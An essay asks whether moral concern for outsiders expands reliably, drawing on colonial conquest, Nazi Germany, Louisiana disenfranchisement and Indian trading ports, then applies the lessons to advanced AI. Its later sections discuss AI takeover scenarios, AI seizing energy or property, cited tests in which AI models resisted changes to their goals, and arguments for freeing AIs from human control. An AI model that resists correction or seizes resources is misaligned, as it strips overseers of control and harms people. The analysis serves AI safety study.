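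Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, looked at whom 73 societies killed in war and found little or no sign that larger and more centralized societies were either more or less likely to kill indiscriminately. Some small societies had strict rules of restraint. Among the Mae Enga of New Guinea, for instance, women, children and the wounded were supposed to be safe. Europeans also developed rules to protect civilians, but generally didn't apply them to the peoples they colonized. With such a small sample, the study could have missed a modest effect, but if moral concern reliably grew with the size of a society, it should have found some evidence of that.

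### Protests that came late

Moral reasoning sometimes restrained conquerors. In 1550 Charles V, who ruled Spain and its empire, ordered a halt to new conquests in the Americas until a panel at Valladolid had considered whether they were just. It is hard to think of another conqueror who did this. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that the Indians were natural slaves, in Aristotle's sense, and that war against them was a lawful way to end human sacrifice and prepare them for Christianity. The friar Bartolomé de las Casas answered that they were fully rational, had legitimate governments of their own, and could become Christians only through persuasion.

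The judges met again in 1551 and never issued a joint verdict. Las Casas had more success with legislation. He had pressed for the New Laws of 1542, which banned the enslavement of Indians and freed many people. The laws also limited the settlers' right to Indian labor, but colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce the limits, and Charles withdrew some of them. Las Casas had earlier proposed bringing in African slaves to spare the Indians, a proposal he later regretted bitterly.

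By the time of the Valladolid debate, Spaniards had been in the Caribbean for almost sixty years, and few of the Taíno people of Hispaniola were left. By one high estimate, the population of central Mexico had fallen from about 25 million in 1518 to 6 million in 1548. Epidemics caused most of these deaths and would have killed a great many people whatever the Spanish had decided at Valladolid.

British humanitarians also acted late. When a parliamentary committee condemned the treatment of native peoples across the empire in 1837, British settlers and soldiers had already killed or removed almost all the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, and fewer than 200 survivors were living in a government settlement on a smaller island. Peoples who vanished left nobody to testify to such committees, so the surviving protests probably understate what happened.

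Legal protections did little to help the Moriori. When Britain annexed the Chatham Islands in 1842, it knew that the Moriori were slaves, and slavery was already illegal in most of the British Empire. A magistrate did not proclaim their release until 1863. Seven years later, a court awarded more than 97% of the land to Māori, most of whom had already left. RNZ reported that the Moriori settlement, which included an apology and 18 million New Zealand dollars, became law in 2021, 159 years after their petition.

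The campaign against Leopold was quicker and more effective. The American writer George Washington Williams published a protest in 1890, Morel helped to found the Congo Reform Association in 1904, and Belgium took the colony away from the king in 1908. The worst of the rubber terror ended, but forced labor continued. Campaigners in Britain and America gained nothing from the Congolese, so this is good evidence that people can act out of intrinsic concern for strangers. It is also evidence that such concern can take a long time to have an effect, since the protests went on for 18 years while the population shrank.

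Decolonization cut the number of people living in territories that didn't govern themselves from about 750 million in 1945, nearly a third of humanity, to fewer than 2 million today. Many Europeans had come to think colonial rule was wrong, but colonized peoples had also organized strikes, boycotts and armed revolts, and two world wars had left the imperial powers short of money and soldiers. Moral change came in time mainly for peoples who had survived in large numbers. Indians and Algerians could win independence because they were still the great majority in their countries. In California and Tasmania, settlers outnumbered the surviving indigenous people, so majority rule gave settlers the government.

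### Conquest as a model for AI

In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses historical conquests to argue that an AI might not need an overwhelming advantage to seize control. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and a moderate lead in weapons, and the Aztec capital fell within about two and a half years. Smallpox helped Cortés enormously, but disease gave no such help to Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured a string of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, because the people there had lived with the same diseases for centuries.

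One objection is that these cases show what a small force can do but are weak evidence of what an AI would want. Cortés arrived already wanting gold and land, and the Aztecs had no part in forming his character. People, however, choose how to train AI systems and can test them before giving them any power. Because of this difference, we can't judge from the history of conquest alone how likely an AI is to behave like Cortés. How reassuring the difference is depends on how well the training works.

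The analogy is more useful as a guide to what the weaker side can do. Most of the army that took the Aztec capital was Native, and much of it came from Tlaxcala, a neighboring state hostile to the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans got promises from Cortés while he still needed their help. Spain rewarded them with self-government and other privileges, many of which they kept for nearly three hundred years, although epidemics killed most Tlaxcalans in the first century.

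## How modern trading states withdrew rights they had granted

Most conquered peoples had never been inside their conquerors' moral circle. But if education, wealth and trade widen moral concern, they should at least protect people who are already citizens. Germany and the United States were among the world's richest, best-educated and most commercial countries, yet each took basic rights away from some of its own citizens.

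### From citizens to victims

Jews had full legal equality throughout Germany from 1871. When Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, about 500,000 Jews lived there, less than 1% of the population.

The new Nazi government excluded German Jews one step at a time. In April 1933 a law dismissed most Jewish civil servants, including judges and professors, but spared those who had fought at the front in the First World War. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away Jews' citizenship and banned them from marrying other Germans. In 1938 the government canceled the licenses of Jewish doctors and lawyers. That November, after Nazis attacked synagogues and shops across the country, it barred Jews from running businesses. Mass deportations from Germany began in October 1941. By 1945 the Nazis and their helpers had murdered about six million Jews, including roughly 165,000 from Germany.

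The order of these steps mattered. Wright thinks people come to respect those they deal with, and the early laws removed Jews from the offices, hospitals and shops where other Germans dealt with them. By 1941, few other Germans still had a Jewish colleague, doctor or customer.

About six million Germans were out of work in early 1932, so Buchanan and Powell's theory that insecurity narrows moral concern explains the start of the persecution fairly well. It explains the later years less well, because the persecution became much more violent in 1938, when Germany had recovered and had almost no unemployment. Buchanan and Powell can still point to the threats the regime invented.

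### Doctors, judges and professors

Education did not keep people out of the Nazi party. The historian Michael Kater estimated that about 45% of German doctors joined it, compared with about a tenth of the population. By the end of the war, roughly two-thirds of university teachers were members. In some districts, occupation officials found that more than 90% of judges and other court officials had belonged. Figures for lawyers in private practice are less complete.

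Many of these people joined to help their careers. Only about 6% of doctors belonged to the Nazi doctors' league before Hitler took power. But their careerism is hardly a defense of the view that education improves people's goals, because they could easily have understood what they were joining.

Non-Jewish doctors and lawyers also stood to gain from the dismissal of Jewish colleagues. In 1933 about 11% of Germany's doctors and 16% of its lawyers were Jewish, with far higher shares in Berlin. Both professions were overcrowded, and each dismissal left patients or clients for those who remained.

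Aaronson makes a narrower claim, that the best minds mostly rejected Nazism, and names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the only exceptions. That list is too short. The physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won Nobel Prizes, were enthusiastic Nazis. So was the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, whose work is still important. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz joined the party in 1938 and won a Nobel Prize in 1973.

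Private contempt for the Nazis didn't achieve much. Aaronson mentions Max Planck as a first-rate scientist who despised Hitler's ideology. Planck went to Hitler in 1933 to argue that expelling Jewish scientists would harm Germany. Hitler refused to listen, and the research society that Planck headed carried out the dismissals.

Even if Aaronson is right about the very best minds, we can infer little from this about education in general. Suppose that the best 50 of 1,000 academics all refuse to join the party, while 650 of the other 950 join. The best minds have rejected the party, but it still has 650 academics to work for it. Eight of the 15 officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates.

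Schools could also spread hatred, and the content of schooling seems to have mattered more than the amount. According to medieval.eu, the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that schooling was the most effective form of Nazi propaganda, ahead of radio and cinema. Germans born in the 1930s were three times as likely to be antisemitic as their grandchildren's generation.

Aaronson also thinks the Allies' greater morality helped them win the war, partly by attracting better scientists. But the atomic bomb that refugee physicists helped build played no part in Germany's defeat, because Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test. The Allies' economies were also more than twice as large as those of the Axis from 1942 onwards. A side with that advantage would probably win whether or not morality helps win wars, so the Allies' victory is weak evidence that it does.

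### Louisiana's voters

During the Second World War, most Black citizens of the American South couldn't vote, although their grandfathers had been able to. After the Civil War, Congress required the Southern states to let Black men vote, and from 1870 the Constitution forbade any state to deny the vote because of race. Federal troops stopped protecting the South's Republican governments in 1877, but Black men in Louisiana kept registering in large numbers despite fraud and violence.

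In 1896 an alliance of Republicans and Populists, supported by Black and poor white voters, made a serious bid for the governorship of Louisiana. The Democrats kept power with the help of fraud, and two years later they gave the state a new constitution. It required voters to be able to read and write or to own property worth $300, but exempted men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote at the start of 1867, when almost no Black men could.

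| Registered voters in Louisiana | 1896 | 1900 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 130,334 | 5,320 | −96% |
| White | 164,088 | 125,437 | −24% |

By 1904 only 1,342 Black voters remained. A law that made everyone register again had removed many voters before the constitution took effect, so the constitution was not solely responsible.

Economic ties did not stop Louisiana from taking the vote away from Black citizens. New Orleans was one of the world's great cotton ports, and planters had depended on Black workers for a century. Planters therefore had a reason to keep these workers in the state, but not to let them vote for better schools or higher taxes on land. Black voters were also valuable allies of the Democrats' opponents, which gave Democrats a reason to disenfranchise them.

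Acemoglu and Robinson argued that the vote turns a brief advantage into lasting power. In Louisiana, that power lasted only as long as somebody was willing to enforce the right to vote. The Supreme Court accepted similar voting rules from Mississippi in 1898, and in 1903 it refused to help Black citizens whom Alabama officials wouldn't register to vote.

### Japanese Americans in California and Hawaii

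In February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed an order that let the army remove anyone it chose from military areas. The army used it to clear the West Coast of people of Japanese descent. The government held about 120,000 of them in camps without charge or trial. Around two-thirds were American citizens. Many had only days to sell their farms, shops and furniture.

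Fear of invasion was surely part of the reason. But Hawaii, which Japan had attacked, had more people of Japanese descent than the whole West Coast, and the authorities there confined fewer than 2,000 of them. People of Japanese descent made up over a third of Hawaii's population, and the islands' economy and the military's building projects depended on them. In California they were less than 2% of the population, and white farmers competed with them. Austin Anson, who represented vegetable growers in Salinas, admitted to the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1942 that the growers had selfish reasons for wanting them gone.

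The comparison is imperfect because Hawaii was under martial law, so the army could already control everyone there, and the army had few ships to spare for moving people to the mainland. Still, if fear alone had determined policy, Hawaii should have had larger camps than the mainland.

### When Christians began to lend

A few cases like these can't show that competition makes minorities less safe, because California and Hawaii differed in many ways. Becker and Pascali (2016), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, used German history as a better test. The medieval Catholic Church forbade Christians to lend at interest but tolerated lending by Jews, and moneylending became the main occupation of German Jews. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestant areas allowed or at least tolerated Christian lending. Jewish lenders there then faced Christian competitors, while those in Catholic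 areas mostly kept their special role in lending.

Becker and Pascali compared 1,298 cities over the two centuries before the Reformation and the two after it. They recorded whether each city killed or expelled Jews in each century, which happened in about 13% of cases. Such persecution became less common overall, but after the Reformation, Protestant cities' chance of persecuting Jews in a given century rose by about 5 percentage points relative to Catholic cities.

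The relative increase in persecution in Protestant cities appeared only where Jews had been moneylenders before 1500, and it was much larger in cities that specialized in trade. In trading cities with Jewish lenders, the share that persecuted Jews rose from about 30% to 40% where rulers became Protestant, and fell from about 40% to 10% where they stayed Catholic. This pattern seems to fit competition better than another possible explanation, that Protestants learned to hate Jews from Martin Luther, who wrote a vicious tract telling rulers to burn synagogues and drive Jews out.

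Becker and Pascali also compared followers of Luther with followers of John Calvin, who was more tolerant of lending at interest and less openly hostile to Jews. If Luther's preaching were the main cause, Lutheran areas should have worsened more than Calvinist ones. The shift was generally larger in Calvinist areas, though the difference was rarely statistically significant.

Historians know about Jewish lending mainly from records that may be fuller for communities that suffered attacks. Becker and Pascali therefore used a city's trade before the Reformation to predict whether it had Jewish lenders, and their estimated effect grew. This method requires that trade affected the change in persecution only through Jewish lending, which is hard to prove.

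### Ports where rivals couldn't copy the trade

The political scientist Saumitra Jha studied Indian towns where Hindus and Muslims needed each other. Muslims dominated trade across the Indian Ocean for close to a thousand years, largely because pilgrims travelling to Mecca made the city a huge market that Hindus couldn't enter. Hindus in the ports had goods to sell, and Muslims could get those goods to buyers overseas.

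Jha (2013), in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, compared 59 medieval ports with other towns. About 10% of the ports had a Hindu-Muslim riot from 1850 to 1950, compared with about 42% of the other towns. After adjusting for geography and history, he estimated that the ports had about one-fifth as many riots as the other towns. From 1950 to 1995, they had about half as many as the other towns.

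Muslim merchants may have chosen towns that were already peaceful, so Jha used small inlets in the medieval coastline, which sheltered ships from storms but had no obvious connection with how tolerant the locals were. Towns that became ports because of these inlets were similarly peaceful. Modern ports weren't especially peaceful, so living by the sea doesn't alone explain the peace.

Trade in general did not bring the same benefit. On land, Hindus could copy Muslim trade by dividing a long route into short stages, and towns on inland routes had somewhat more riots than other towns. Towns where the Mughal emperors had minted coins were rich, but Hindus and Muslims there competed for the court's favor, and these towns were close to twice as prone to riots. Ahmadabad, a former capital where the two groups had competed in this way, had 24 days of rioting in 2002 that killed more than 324 people.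 Surat, a medieval port less than 140 miles away with a similar share of Muslims, has a reputation for staying peaceful.

Jha thinks a useful minority is safest if it shares the gains and the majority can neither seize nor copy what makes it useful. Any Muslim could join the ocean trade, so competition among Muslim merchants kept their prices down. Chinese traders in Indonesia were also useful, but their networks were closed to outsiders, so a small group kept most of the profits and became a tempting target.

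The ports were still peaceful two centuries after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade, which is the most encouraging result for the directional argument. Tolerance seems to have outlasted its original economic basis, though Muslims were still useful to Hindus in other ways. In 2005 Muslims were about 18% of the urban population in districts run from medieval ports but close to 40% of the small traders, so many Hindus still had practical reasons to get on with them. The ports don't show what would have happened if Muslims had lost every economic role.

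### Cities that forgot old hatreds

Trade might also weaken an existing hatred. When plague reached Germany in 1348, many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both then and in the twentieth century. In towns that had murdered their Jews during the plague, attacks on Jews in the 1920s were six times as likely as in the others, and the Nazis' share of the vote in 1928 was 1.5 times as high.

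The link between a plague massacre in a city and antisemitism there 600 years later essentially disappeared in the cities of the Hanseatic League, a network of northern trading towns. It was also weaker in southern cities that were open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Newcomers may have diluted local traditions, so trade might be only part of the reason.

Commerce had not protected Jews during the plague. Voigtländer and Voth found that massacres were somewhat more common in towns with market rights and in self-governing imperial cities. Jews played a larger part in the economy there, so they were probably more useful, but people who owed them money also had more to gain from their deaths.

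Historians dispute the whole finding. Guinnane and Hoffman, in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, say that statistical and historical errors undermine it. *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman* (2022) answers that the two critics addressed only small subsets of the results. Joseph Francis later recoded the historical sources with language models and also judged the findings fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026), in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, reply that the results stay similar even with his data. The Hanseatic result deserves extra caution, since only 36 of the 325 towns belonged to the League.

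### Why replaceable people were in more danger

In both Germany and India, minorities were safer when their work complemented the majority's than when it competed with it. Voigtländer and Voth support this only indirectly, because they measured trade rather than who competed with whom.

An example shows why a competitor is in more danger. Suppose a town has one Jewish lender and 100 borrowers, each of whom gains 5 a year from the loans. Expelling the lender would cost the town 500 a year. Now suppose ten Christians start lending too, while the Jewish lender remains as skilled and honest as before. Expelling the Jewish lender would now cost each borrower only 1, or 100 in total, because they could borrow from somebody else. Each of the ten rivals would gain 30, or 300 in total, so the town as a whole would gain 200.

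A minority with rare skills is hard to replace until schools teach those skills to everyone else. Jha suggests that public education in Europe and the United States may have put educated minorities at greater risk for this reason. German medicine fits this pattern, since universities had trained more than enough non-Jewish doctors to take over Jewish practices.

Supplying labor or trade that complements what another group has mainly protects people from expulsion and attack. Louisiana's planters couldn't replace their Black workers, but those workers still lost the vote. They had less protection than merchants with contacts in Mecca, partly because a landowner backed by the law can force someone to pick cotton, while nobody could force the merchants' contacts to keep trading.

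Competition explains the Nazis' early laws much better than it explains the murders. By the end of 1938, Jews in Germany had lost nearly every position that another German could want. Most of the Jews whom the Nazis killed lived in Poland and the Soviet Union and had never competed with Germans for anything. Germany was severely short of workers during the war, yet in two days in November 1943 the SS and police in occupied Poland shot about 42,000 Jewish forced laborers whose work was useful to the German war effort.

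### What undid the reversals

A defender of the directional argument can reply that these reversals didn't last. West Germany's 1949 constitution restored citizenship to those who had lost it on racial grounds. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 let Black Southerners vote again, and in 1988 Congress apologized to Japanese Americans and paid each survivor $20,000. If societies usually correct such reversals, history could still tend toward wider moral concern.

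In Germany, defeat in war removed the regime that had withdrawn Jews' rights. The Soviet Union and the United States fought because Germany had attacked or declared war on them, and none of the Allies went to war to save the Jews. Removing the regime took foreign rivals strong enough to conquer the country, because neither trade nor moral argument inside Germany had done it.

The return of the vote to Black Louisianans fits the claimed mechanisms better. The civil rights movement asked Americans to live up to a constitution they already accepted, much as Singer would expect. Black customers could also withhold their business, as they did in the year-long bus boycott in Montgomery, Alabama. But power also mattered. Millions of Black Southerners had moved to northern states, where politicians needed their votes, and the Soviet Union was using segregation to embarrass the United States abroad.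 Within about two years of the Voting Rights Act, the share of Louisiana's Black adults who were registered to vote rose from about 32% to 59%.

Courts were less reliable at restoring rights. The Supreme Court struck down exemptions based on grandfathers' votes in 1915, but states found other ways to stop Black people from voting. In December 1944 the Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and on the same day ruled that the government couldn't go on detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. By then many families had been in the camps for more than two years. The Court also weakened an earlier correction in 2013, when it disabled the part of the Voting Rights Act that required states with a history of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules.

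The 1988 payments are the best evidence for intrinsic concern. Japanese Americans were well under 1% of the population, and most taxpayers gained nothing by compensating them. Japanese American members of Congress worked hard for the law, but they needed the votes of many colleagues who had few Japanese American constituents.

These corrections also came too late for many of the people who needed them. A man who lost his vote in Louisiana at the age of 21 in 1898 would have been 88 when the Voting Rights Act passed. Some losses are also permanent. Suppose a minority suffers a reversal once every ten generations on average, and that one reversal in ten destroys it and it recovers from the rest. Its chance of being destroyed is about 1% per generation, or about 18% over twenty generations. A history of only the minorities that survived would contain only recoveries.

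## Whether the conditions for wider concern would hold with advanced AI

Japanese Americans were safer in Hawaii than in California partly because Hawaii's economy depended on their work. Black citizens in Louisiana lost the vote once nobody with enough power was willing to enforce their right to it. Cases like these suggest that concern for outsiders grew and lasted under particular conditions, and Popper's test for any trend is whether its conditions will last. The table lists five conditions that recur in the historical record and how advanced AI would likely affect each in relations between AI systems and humans.

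| Condition | Likely effect of advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Each side needed the other | Weakens it, and removes it if machines can run their own power stations and factories |
| Neither side could win cheaply | Weakens it as AI gets more powerful |
| Partners met again | Keeps it, but it helps less if one side can foresee the end of the partnership |
| Partners were hard to replace | Removes it for any work that a copy of the AI can do cheaply |
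| People shared emotions and vulnerabilities | Keeps some of the emotional habits, through human writing, but few of the vulnerabilities |

Most of these conditions could still hold between AIs. Two systems of similar strength might need each other's resources and be unable to defeat each other easily. AI could therefore weaken the conditions for including humans while leaving those for cooperation among the powerful largely intact, so one of McCluskey's two claims could be true without the other.

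### How far AI replaces skilled work

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software that the company judged it too dangerous to release publicly. AI is changing academic research too. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) disclose that ChatGPT helped them refine their ideas, prepare figures and check how they presented their mathematics, and that Claude proposed corrections to their proofs.

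People take years to learn these skills. But Ao and Wu write that the research questions, model and results are their own, and that they checked every proof. AI complemented their work, although it may have substituted for an editor or a research assistant. Neither example shows how many people have lost work.

Physical work has changed less. Salib and Goldstein say people are still far better than machines at most tasks that involve handling complicated objects, such as folding laundry, though the robots they cite are from 2022 and 2024. They don't expect this advantage to last very long.

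Amodei argues that if AI is better at only 90% of a job, a worker who does the remaining 10% becomes much more productive. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI takes over nine of them. The worker can now finish ten jobs in the time one used to take, and could earn more if there are enough customers. If AI takes over the tenth hour too, the job no longer needs the worker. Wages could therefore rise for years and then fall quickly, so rising wages would be poor evidence that people will stay useful.

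### Comparative advantage in numbers

AI could become better than people at every task and still gain by hiring them. Suppose an AI can produce 50 designs or 10 repairs with an hour of computing, while a person can produce 1 design or 2 repairs in an hour. The AI gives up 5 designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in repairs.

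If the AI gives the person 2 designs for each repair, the person does 2 repairs in an hour and gets 4 designs instead of the 1 they could have made alone. The AI saves 12 minutes, makes 10 designs in that time and gives the person 4, so it gains 6. Both are better off, even though the AI is five times as good at repairs.

But the person also needs food, land and energy. Suppose the amount that supports each hour of the person's work would yield 15 designs if the AI used it to run more computers. Two repairs are worth at most 10 designs to the AI, so it would not willingly pay a wage that covers what the person uses. Trade still benefits both sides at each moment, but the person can't live on it. Something like this happened to horses. The United States had roughly 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960, although a horse could pull as much as before.

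The outcome depends on what the AI is short of. If it has plenty of energy but too few chips, the resources that support a person might yield only 3 extra designs, and a wage of 4 would be enough. Salib and Goldstein make the same distinction, using the example of an AI whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it may pay people well to maintain its servers, because people don't need chips to survive. If it is short of energy, it has an incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors, so more powerful AI wouldn't necessarily be worse for people.

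Comparative advantage also depends on computing staying scarce. If chips became so cheap that an extra hour of computing cost the equivalent of 5 designs, the AI could use that hour to do 10 repairs. The person's 2 repairs would then be worth 1 design, which is no more than the person could make without trading.

Amodei expects something like this eventually. He agrees that comparative advantage will keep people relevant in the short term, and that it could do so even if AI were better at everything, as long as AI stayed expensive at some tasks or needed different resources. But he thinks that in the long run AI will become so broadly effective and cheap that this argument will no longer apply, and our current economic system "will no longer make sense".

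Amodei suggests a large universal basic income as part of the answer. He also imagines an economy in which AI systems give resources to humans based on what the systems judge worth rewarding, with that judgment ultimately derived from human values. In that economy, trade would no longer protect people, and they would depend on the AI systems having the right values.

*What will remain for people to do* gives two further reasons why paid work might survive. People may prefer some things that a human has made or done, and they may insist that a human make certain moral decisions. Both could keep many people employed, but they depend on other people having money to spend. Salib and Goldstein speculate that an AI trained on human writing might come to prefer human work for its own sake, which would do more to keep people employed.

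### Who owns the land and energy

In the example, someone who owns nothing can't outbid an AI that would pay 15 for what the person needs to live. But someone who owns twice the land and energy they need can live on half and rent out the rest for up to 15, which is more than they could earn by working. The same advance in AI that ruins the first person makes the second richer, so whether they can live well depends on what they own.

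Ownership is only useful if others respect it. If the rent is 12, the AI gains 3 an hour from renting and 6 from the owner's repairs, for a total of 9. Taking all of the owner's land and energy would bring it 30 an hour. Trade benefits both sides, but the AI does better by seizing the property unless it would lose more than 21 an hour by doing so or it cares about the owner. A company or government using AI could also do the seizing.

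Human courts and police enforce property rights today. To protect people against a much more capable AI, those institutions would have to stay strong enough to stop it, and they would have to keep serving people who had little left to offer.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments may not keep serving people. On the paper's account, they do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need human work. For over a century, about 60% of American national income has gone to labor. Workers spend their wages on things they want, which gives businesses a reason to make them. If AI did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it on an unprecedented scale.

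Governments also need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. Even a dictator needs guards who will obey, as Amodei also noted. Governments funded by oil can ignore their citizens more, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes from AI companies.

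In the milder outcome they describe, people stay rich but lose influence, because AI systems make most economic decisions and use most of the resources. In the more extreme one, AI outbids people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities, even though the economy is booming. Neither outcome requires an AI to plan a takeover. Each company or ministry that replaces people with AI may just be trying to keep up with its competitors.

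A basic income would help people pay for what they need, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that it could also make them more dependent on the state. A government that collects 80 of every 100 dollars from workers would soon run out of money if they stopped work. If AI companies instead provided 95 of every 100 dollars and everyone else lived on government payments, a strike would hardly hurt the government but could ruin the strikers by cutting off their income.

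Other things besides economic need also keep governments decent. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. Pensioners do well in many rich countries although most have stopped working. But they can vote, and most of the workers who support them expect to retire one day. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a government no longer needs some people economically, but they don't show what would happen if governments stopped needing nearly everyone at once.

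Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. In their account, each loss of human influence leads to further losses. Jedlička thinks that people who expected to lose their livelihoods would organize to resist, and that the resulting conflict could slow, reverse or redirect the spread of AI. The largest disruptions might even come before anyone has built powerful AI, because people expect it.

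This is a good reason to doubt that events will unfold smoothly, and it makes the worst outcomes less likely. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. But they expect companies profiting from AI to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and they expect AI to help states predict and prevent unrest. If they are right, people will resist most effectively by organizing before their work loses its value, while strikes still do damage and soldiers are still human.

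### Legal rights for AIs

To protect humans, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. At present an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has reason to switch it off or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist.

They model this as a game. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would be better off if neither did.

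In their view, a promise not to switch AIs off wouldn't solve the problem, because humans would give something up and get little in return, so AIs would expect them to break it. Contracts are different because both sides gain. A person might give an AI some computing time in return for a new vaccine, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In the model, each such deal gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two can keep dealing for as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 deals, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

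The model leaves out the fact that a gain now is usually worth more than the same gain later. Salib and Goldstein say that including this would, in general, just mean that more deals were needed, but if the two sides discount the future too heavily, no number of deals is enough. If each side values the next deal at a fraction d of the present one, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which is more than 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At a d of 0.999, it is worth only 3,000. If the two sides made one deal a day, and discounted future deals only for the chance that the partnership would end, peace would hold as long as that chance was below about 20% a year. With one deal a year, it would have to be below 0.06%. But the payoffs are just illustrations, and billions of contracts could make trade far more valuable.

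Each side also has to trust the other, because a side that keeps the peace while the other attacks gets nothing. If trade is worth 6,000 in total to each side, keeping the peace makes sense only if the other side is at least 50% likely to keep it too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help partly by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

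Salib and Goldstein cite the Indian ports that Jha studied as evidence that trade leads to lasting peace. But those ports were peaceful partly because Hindus couldn't copy what Muslim merchants did, while AI companies are trying to copy nearly everything people do. Salib and Goldstein also cite an experiment that gave some Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, which made them more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence that humans would keep their side of a bargain than that AIs would keep theirs.

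Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal fails if people lose even their comparative advantage, or if an AI becomes so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. They think an AI would have to be very powerful to reach that point, because it would have to win before people could destroy what it wanted, for example by crippling the factories that make the most advanced chips. Threatening these factories is attractive because AIs need the chips more than people do.

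An AI might foresee that it will eventually reach that point. Salib and Goldstein note that their peaceful outcome requires trade with no fixed end. If both sides knew which deal would be the last, each would do better to attack than to make that deal, so each would want to attack before the other did. Rights could also bring the end sooner by letting an AI earn the money to make itself more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs duties along with rights, such as a duty not to improve themselves without human oversight. They even suggest forbidding AIs from getting better at some of the tasks people still do best. Such a law would preserve one of the conditions for peace, but only if humans could enforce it against the AIs it was meant to restrain.

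### Inherited values

Trade and law are meant to give an AI an incentive to treat people well. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, calls this contractual alignment and distinguishes it from natural alignment, in which an AI discovers the same moral values we have. Natural alignment is close to what the directional argument calls convergence. Sekatskaya thinks natural alignment is possible but will fail if people try to control AIs by force, because an AI won't willingly keep norms that people use to suppress it. Sekatskaya therefore prefers a social contract between humans and AIs. Humans could offer AIs freedom from control, which is valuable but hard to take back once AIs have it.

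The best reason to expect AI to care about people may be that it learns from them. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because their training text contains both. In his view, language models lack the drives to survive and compete that living things evolved, and they get their goals from their users. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them, arguing that a mind without values to determine what was relevant would have to consider an impossible number of options before acting.

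Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent system needs some sense of what is relevant. But having that sense doesn't make the system kind, since a skilled con artist also knows what matters to other people. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI models already resisted attempts to change their goals, so the absence of evolved drives may not be enough to make AI safe. If a model gets its goals from its users, its treatment of outsiders will depend partly on what those users want.

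Even if Heylighen is right about current models, he describes inheritance, in which agents keep the values they started with, rather than convergence. Suppose someone trained two equally capable systems, one on modern writing and the other on the writings of a slaveholding society. If values converge, both systems would come to oppose slavery, but if values are inherited, the second would probably defend it. A modern model that condemns slavery is consistent with both explanations, so we can't use it to determine which is correct.

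The difference affects how much people can rely on AI to behave well. If values converge, a system that starts with bad ones should improve as it becomes more capable. If AI inherits its values from human writing, its makers have to choose the training well and make sure later training doesn't undo it. The AI would also inherit what people have written about enemies and those they considered inferior, as well as about human rights. History still matters on this view, because centuries of moral change shaped the texts, but the view doesn't imply that the change will continue without people.

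### Rules among AIs and the cost of keeping humans

Another argument for convergence is that many AIs would have to live with one another, so they would need ways to settle disputes and agree on who owns what. The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people respect property because they expect everyone else to, and that a system almost everybody relies on is risky to disturb. On this view, secure property doesn't depend on affection or shared values. If AIs and humans used the same system, an AI that took human property might make other AIs worry about their own.

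This is a promising way for humans to keep what they own even if they are no longer useful. But people have often protected one another's property while denying outsiders the same protection. American settlers could rely on the courts to protect their farms, even when the land had recently belonged to Native people. Settlers did not see the loss of Native land as a threat to their own property, because the rule about whom the law protected was clear. AIs could draw an equally clear line between themselves and humans. The argument therefore supports the claim that AIs would cooperate with one another much more strongly than the claim that they would include humans.

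Defenders of convergence can also reply that an advanced AI might give up very little by keeping humans alive. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that could build across the solar system would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet alone. The less the AI would lose by sparing humans, the less it has to care about them to do so. If humans would lose 1,000 units by being destroyed and the AI would lose 1 unit by sparing them, it would spare them as long as it gave each unit of their loss more than a thousandth of the weight it gave each unit of its own.

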